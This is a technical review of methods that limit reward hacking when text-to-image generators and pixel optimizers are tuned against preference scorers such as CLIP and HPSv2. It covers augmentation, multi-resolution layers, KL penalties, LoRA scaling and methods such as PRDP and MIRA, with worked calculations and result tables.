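If a check finds a fault, an above-average preference score drops to the average, while a below-average score stays as it was. An image earns nothing extra for passing. Ban and colleagues also tried giving a bonus for passing, which gives the generator one more score to exploit. With the bonus, the generator beat the untrained one in 52.6% of comparisons, compared with 63.5% when the checks could only cancel a reward.

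The checks alone did not improve the overall result, since a generator trained without them won 64.2% of comparisons. The two generators failed on different prompts, though, and averaging their weights raised the figure to 66.0%. In blind votes on Arena, the combined version of FLUX.2-dev scored 1202, compared with 1133 for the generator before fine-tuning, which corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. Ban and colleagues work partly for the company that runs Arena, and they trained each version only once. Their rewards also included checklists of what each prompt asked for, so the human votes support the whole combination more than the checks alone.

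## Can an ordinary scorer be used if the search is restricted?

A developer can also keep an ordinary scorer and restrict the optimizer. When the optimizer changes pixels directly, the restrictions are meant to steer it away from patterns that only the scorer responds to. When it changes a generator's weights or starting noise, they are meant to keep the images close to those the base model would have made.

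### Scoring altered copies of the image

Augmentation replaces the score of an image with the average score of many randomly cropped, shifted or distorted copies:

$$r_{\text{aug}}(x,c)=\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[r(a(x),c)\big],$$

where $a$ is one random alteration. *FuseDream* (2021), a method that uses CLIP to search among the images a trained generator can draw, calls this average AugCLIP.

The linear scorer with weights of size 0.001 and random signs shows why averaging helps. Moving each of the 150,528 values by 1/255 in the direction of its weight raises the score by 0.59. If the picture then shifts sideways by one pixel, each change is multiplied by a neighbouring pixel's weight, whose sign matches only half the time, so almost all of the gain disappears. Averaging the score over 64 different shifts is equivalent to averaging 64 weights for each pixel, which shrinks their typical size from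 0.001 to 0.0001. The best invisible pattern then gains only about 0.06. A large red patch keeps its effect under small shifts because neighbouring pixels inside it have similar weights.

Frans, Soros and Witkowski (2021) built augmentation into *CLIPDraw*, which draws with curves. They report that without augmentation, optimization can produce drawings that score well but are unrecognizable to people. Limiting the optimizer to curves is therefore not enough to prevent adversarial images.

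Kim and Sim's flattened reward takes the worst score among tiny changes to an image, while augmentation takes the average over much larger ones. Augmentation requires one pass through the scorer per copy, so 64 copies take 64 times as much scoring at every step. Averaging doesn't remove features that survive cropping and shifting. Ganz and Elad used augmented copies when they made pictures with CLIPAG alone, and some of the pictures still contained words from the caption. Augmentation also doesn't correct a scorer's bias toward vivid colour, since cropping a picture doesn't make its colours less vivid.

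### Optimizing several resolutions at once

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, get recognizable pictures from ordinary CLIP models without a generator or any extra training. Their method writes the image as a sum of layers at different resolutions, from a single pixel up to 224 by 224:

$$x=\sum_k \text{enlarge}(p_k).$$

The optimizer changes all the layers $p_k$ together to raise the CLIP score.

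A calculation shows why this favours visible shapes. Suppose the input gradient in a block of 16 by 16 pixels has a random-looking part of ±0.001 and a smooth part of 0.0002, the same for every pixel. The random part is five times larger, so ordinary gradient ascent mostly adds grain. In the layer where one value controls the whole block, the gradient is the sum over all 256 pixels. The smooth part adds up to 0.051, while the random part mostly cancels and leaves about 0.016. With the same step size, this layer moves the whole block about 50 times as far as the finest layer moves a single pixel.

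The method changes which images the optimizer reaches first. It does not shrink the set of images the optimizer can reach, because the finest layer can still draw any image, including an adversarial one. Most of the variation in photographs is also in broad shapes, and Fort and Whitaker report that their pictures have a similar balance between coarse and fine detail.

This result rules out the claim that only robust models have usable gradients. The gradient of an ordinary CLIP model contains information about what a described object looks like, along with a larger amount of high-frequency noise. Averaging over altered copies and summing over blocks both bring out the useful information. It is still true that following the raw pixel gradient of an ordinary model usually produces grain, and that a robust model needs less help. In Ganz and Elad's drawing test, adding augmentation to ordinary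 CLIP improved the results more than making CLIP robust did.

Optimizing an image as a sum of layers at different resolutions adds little compute, because the scorer still processes one image per step and summing the layers is fast. The method mainly suppresses fine patterns, so it doesn't stop visible exploits. If CLIP scores repeated objects or written words too highly, the coarse layers can still produce them.

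### Penalizing distance from the base model

A generator can also restrict the search, because it has already learned what pictures usually look like. The KL penalty keeps the tuned generator close to its original distribution, and the best distribution under this penalty is $p_{\text{base}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$, rescaled to add up to 1.

The KL penalty allows much more movement in some directions than in others. Suppose the base model's images vary in vividness with a standard deviation of 1 and in a grain pattern with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the scorer adds one point per unit of either. For a normal distribution and a linear score, the average image moves in each direction by the base model's variance in that direction divided by $\beta$. At $\beta=0.5$, vividness moves by 2 and grain by only 0.0002. The penalty therefore suppresses the same kind of pattern that adversarial training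 teaches a scorer to ignore, as long as the base model rarely draws that pattern. It restrains vividness much less, because the base model already draws both dull and vivid pictures.

The penalty can also keep images matched to the prompt when the score doesn't depend on it. Suppose a picture of a sunset scores two points higher than typical pictures of cats, and the base model draws it for the prompt "cat" once in a million images. The sunset becomes as likely as the cats only when the factor $e^{2/\beta}$ reaches a million, which requires $\beta$ to be below about 0.14. At larger values of $\beta$, the generator can draw higher-scoring cats without switching to the sunset.

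In the experiments with 45 animals, Deng and colleagues could not compute the penalty on finished images, because many different paths through the sampler lead to the same picture. They penalized the change in the whole path $\bar{x}=(x_0,\dots,x_T)$ instead, which is never smaller than the change in the distribution of images. PRDP then avoids maximizing the penalized score directly. For two images $a$ and $b$ made for the same prompt, the best generator has to satisfy

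$$\log\frac{p(\bar{x}^a)}{p_{\text{base}}(\bar{x}^a)}-\log\frac{p(\bar{x}^b)}{p_{\text{base}}(\bar{x}^b)}=\frac{r(x_0^a,c)-r(x_0^b,c)}{\beta},$$

and training minimizes the squared difference between the two sides. If image $a$ scores higher, the generator has to raise the probability of its path, relative to the base model, by a set amount and no further. The method also caps how far the generator can move from its most recent version in one round. Without that cap, the pictures soon turned into meaningless noise.

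PRDP collapsed under the weak penalty of $\beta=0.1$. At $\beta=10$, the generator kept the animals in its images and still scored clearly higher on aesthetics than the base model. HPSv2 and PickScore, which served as checks, rose as $\beta$ increased.

These values of $\beta$ don't carry over to other scorers or methods. By the formula, $\beta=10$ would make an image scoring one point higher only 1.1 times as likely, which is hard to reconcile with the large improvement. The code printed with the paper averages over the 50 sampling steps, whereas the formula sums over them. If Deng and colleagues trained with this code, a stated $\beta$ of 10 is equivalent to at most 0.2 in the formula.

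The right weight also depends on the scorer's scale. For HPSv2 and PickScore, Deng and colleagues used weights of $3\times10^{-5}$ or less. A difference of 0.01 in HPSv2 divided by $3\times10^{-5}$ is about 333, while one aesthetic point divided by 10 is 0.1. Relative to the score, the penalty was therefore thousands of times weaker in the runs on preference scorers. PRDP raised HPSv2 from 0.2855 to 0.3471 on animal prompts in those runs, but they are weak evidence on whether a KL penalty prevents reward hacking with such scorers.

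### Scaling back and stopping early

Scaling the LoRA is a way to stay near the base model that takes less computation. A trained layer computes $W_0x+\alpha BAx$, where $\alpha=1$ gives the fully trained generator and $\alpha=0$ the base model. Clark and colleagues found that the pictures change smoothly as $\alpha$ moves between these values.

They compared this with early stopping and a KL penalty. Each generator trained on HPSv2 with DRaFT-LV, and PickScore, a close relative of HPSv2, served as the check. For early stopping, they evaluated versions saved along the way. For the KL penalty, they trained several generators with different weights on the term

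$$\beta\,\lVert\epsilon_{\text{tuned}}-\epsilon_{\text{base}}\rVert^2,$$

the squared difference between the noise that the two generators predict. Scaling the LoRA worked best. It and early stopping also need only one training run, whereas each new KL weight needs another.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the KL penalty, which Clark and colleagues computed only at the last of the 50 sampling steps. Training on that step changed the generator's behaviour at all 50, so the penalty did not measure most of the change.

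In the vividness example, true quality peaks at an average vividness of 2 and falls back to the base model's level at 4. If a generator has reached 4, halving its change from the base model brings it back to 2. Stopping halfway through training or choosing $\beta=0.5$ would also give 2, so in this simple case all three methods select a point on the same line. Real training doesn't follow a straight line, and the methods can differ, but each still needs some outside judgment of quality to choose the setting.

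With LoRA scaling, users can choose the scale after training, and separately for each picture. Clark and colleagues also mixed a LoRA trained on PickScore with one trained on HPSv2. The resulting images had traits of both and were more saturated and detailed than the base model's, so mixing gives control over style but doesn't remove the oversaturation. Ordinary weight decay, which shrinks the trained weights a little at every update, also pulls a LoRA towards the base model, and it improved their results slightly.

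Deciding when to stop is difficult because the available measures disagree. In *DiT-Air*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a large text-to-image generator at Apple, fine-tuned it on a selected set of images without using a scorer, and then fine-tuned it on HPSv2 with a method similar to DRaFT. The table gives the results after each stage.

| After this stage | FID | PickScore | Aesthetic score | GenEval | T2I-CompBench |
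|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main training | 13.0 | 20.7 | 5.62 | 74.2 | 51.7 |
| Fine-tuning on selected images | 22.5 | 21.5 | 5.89 | 79.0 | 55.3 |
| Fine-tuning on HPSv2 | 32.2 | 22.1 | 6.21 | 82.9 | 59.5 |

Someone watching PickScore, the aesthetic score or either benchmark would have had no reason to stop, but someone watching FID would have stopped before the scorer came into use. Chen and colleagues consider FID less reliable after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning deliberately changes the distribution of images. Fine-tuning on selected images raised FID by 9.5 and training on HPSv2 raised it by 9.7, so a rise in FID alone does not indicate reward hacking. The rise does show that the generator moved away from ordinary photographs, and the other scores cannot show whether people would like the new images better.

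### Choosing when the restriction applies

The base model and the fine-tuned generator can also take turns within a single picture. The 2024 paper *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, which argues that collapse is inevitable without a restriction, proposes annealed importance guidance. At each sampling step $t$, it blends the noise predictions of both models:

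$$\hat\epsilon=(1-\gamma(t))\,\epsilon_{\text{base}}+\gamma(t)\,\epsilon_{\text{tuned}}.$$

The weight $\gamma(t)$ starts at 0, when the image is pure noise, and grows to 1 by the end. The base model determines the layout, which preserves variety, and the fine-tuned generator then refines the details.

Clark and colleagues found that a LoRA active only for the last few steps barely changed the images. In the reverse experiment, they switched the LoRA off partway and found that applying it early also helps. A schedule that begins with the base model therefore gives up part of what training achieved. It also needs two predictions at every step, which roughly doubles the time per image.

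This kind of guidance should work best against collapse to one composition. It should help less with oversaturation, because colour and texture take shape mostly in later steps, where the fine-tuned generator has the most influence. Optimizing against a scorer that rewards neon colours can still produce them, though in more varied scenes.

*GARDO*, published in December 2025, varies the restriction between images instead of between steps. An ordinary KL penalty discourages every departure from the base model, including good images that the base model would rarely produce. *GARDO* applies the penalty only to images whose scores are uncertain, so training can move further from the base model where the scorer is more reliable. It also updates the reference model during training and gives larger rewards to good images that differ from the others.

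Uncertainty does not identify every error, though. Several scorers trained on the same human choices may all give higher scores to more vivid images without limit, and their agreement would make the estimated uncertainty low. Moving the reference also weakens the limit on the total distance from the original model. In the vividness example, suppose the penalty lets the average move by 1 from the current reference, and the reference then moves to match it. The KL for each move is only 0.5. After four rounds, the average is at 4, the KL from the original model is 8, and the images are no better than at the start. The uncertainty estimate would have to reveal the problem before then.

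### Keeping each image close to its original

Researchers who optimize the starting noise usually keep it similar to ordinary random noise. *MIRA* (October 2025) argues that this is not enough, because small changes to the noise can produce very different images.

Its proof uses a simplified sampler that multiplies the image by a number $\theta$ at each step and adds noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. After many steps, the KL divergence between the images from two starting points $z_1$ and $z_2$ is about

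$$\frac{\theta^2-1}{2\sigma^2}\,(z_1-z_2)^2.$$

With $\theta=2$ and $\sigma=0.1$, the multiplier is 150, so two starting points 0.1 apart give a divergence of 1.5. The proof shows only that the multiplier can be large. The evidence that it is large for Stable Diffusion is a set of example images.

The proposed remedy is to penalize the change in the images themselves. Starting from noise $z_0$, the method looks for noise $z$ that minimizes

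$$-r(x_0,c)+\beta\sum_t\sigma_t^2\Big(\lVert s(x_t\mid z_0,c)\rVert^2-\lVert s(x_t\mid z,c)\rVert^2\Big),$$

where $s$ is the direction in which the diffusion model would change a half-finished image to make it more probable. The sum stands in for the KL divergence, which is too hard to compute.

The printed algorithm is hard to reconcile with this purpose. It computes the first half of the sum once, from the original noise, and keeps it fixed. A constant has no gradient, so the optimizer only makes the second half larger, without comparing the new image with the original. *MIRA* reports that its images stayed close to the base model's as measured by this same sum, but that is weak evidence because the method optimizes the sum. CMMD, a separate distance between sets of images, is better evidence. It was 0.063 between the base model's images and MIRA's, against 0.281 for Direct Noise Optimization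 (DNO), an earlier method that restricts only the noise. The term evidently restrains the optimizer, though the derivation does not explain why.

In a study, 100 volunteers compared the two methods on animal prompts, with Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the generator and the aesthetic predictor as the scorer. They saw two images side by side in random order and chose the one they would rather get for the prompt. An answer of "neither" or "both" counted as half a vote for each. The new method won 80.30% of the comparisons. With the newer SDXL and HPSv2 as the scorer, it won only 55.75% against DNO, and with SDXL-Turbo it won 63.35% against ReNO.

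The figure is high as much because DNO did badly as because the new method did well. The table gives automatic results for the aesthetic predictor, and its last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred each method's image to the base model's.

| Method | Minutes per image | Aesthetic score | CLIP score | Preferred to the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.04 | 5.37 | | |
| Best of 50 base-model images | 1.64 | 6.11 | 24.07 | 55.55% |
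| DNO | 5 | 9.04 | 22.96 | 42.22% |
| *MIRA* | 5 | 5.65 | 25.96 | 60.00% |

DNO raised the aesthetic score by 3.68 points, but GPT-4o judged the resulting images worse than the untouched ones. The new method gained 0.28 points, about 8% as much. Making 50 images and choosing the highest-scoring one gained 0.74 points in a third of the time. On 45 prompts, a win rate of 60% is 27 wins, and chance would give 22 or 23, give or take about 3. The restriction prevents the damage that DNO does, but these figures don't show whether people would prefer the result to an ordinary image.

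Part of the explanation is the weight $\beta$, which controls how far the optimizer can raise the score. Raising $\beta$ lowered the score and improved the match with the prompt, as in PRDP. At any weight, each image needs 50 rounds of 100 sampling steps, about 5,000 in all, and takes 125 times as long as ordinary sampling. When a rival method that chooses among several half-finished images was given the same computing time, GPT-4o preferred its images on the aesthetic task 62% of the time.

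This approach is less prone to collapse than fine-tuning because each picture starts from its own noise, but the scorer's biases remain. A penalty strong enough to prevent oversaturated colours also prevents most of the improvement the scorer was meant to bring.

### How does restriction compare with a robust scorer?

Clark and colleagues, Deng and colleagues, and *MIRA* tested their restrictions only on ordinary scorers. The closest comparison with a robust scorer is Ganz and Elad's drawing test, which concerned augmentation and used neither a trained generator nor a preference scorer.

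The arithmetic of the KL penalty suggests that a robust scorer would help most when no base model constrains the image. If the base model almost never draws a certain kind of grain, a penalty of reasonable strength already keeps that grain out, so a scorer that ignores it adds little. Pixel optimization has no base model, so the scorer's gradients matter much more there. This matches the guidance experiments, where robustness helped pixel optimization much more than it helped a diffusion model.

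A robust scorer might still help a restricted generator by letting the developer loosen the restriction. A given KL budget would go towards changes people can see, so a smaller $\beta$ might be safe. The gain would be limited, because a looser penalty also lets the generator move further towards the scorer's learned tastes and towards collapse, and adversarial training removes neither problem.
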